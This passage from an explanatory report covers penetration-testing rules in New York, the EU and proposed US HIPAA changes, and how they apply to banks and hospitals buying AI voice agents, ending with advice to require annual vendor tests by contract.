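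Some buyers must test their systems by law. New York's financial regulator requires most of the companies it licenses to run penetration tests at least once a year. Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, regulators select financial institutions that must undergo tests imitating real attackers, normally at least every three years. Neither rule is specific to AI, so a bank with a voice agent still has to decide how much of it to include in the tests.

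US health companies may face a similar requirement, but not soon. In January 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed changes to the Security Rule under HIPAA, the main US law on health data. The changes would require penetration tests at least every 12 months and vulnerability scans at least every six months, according to Higgins and Hafkey in *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*.

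The department has moved the planned date for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the work as "long term actions". *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, predicts that only some of the proposals will survive, probably the less controversial ones. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports nearly 5,000 comments on the proposal and a letter from more than 100 health systems and other provider organisations asking the department to withdraw it.

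The existing Security Rule remains fully enforceable in the meantime, according to Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule update delayed until 2027*. The rule requires a risk analysis but doesn't mention penetration tests by name. So a hospital that buys a voice agent for its appointment line can't count on the law to make the vendor test it every year, and should require annual tests in the contract.
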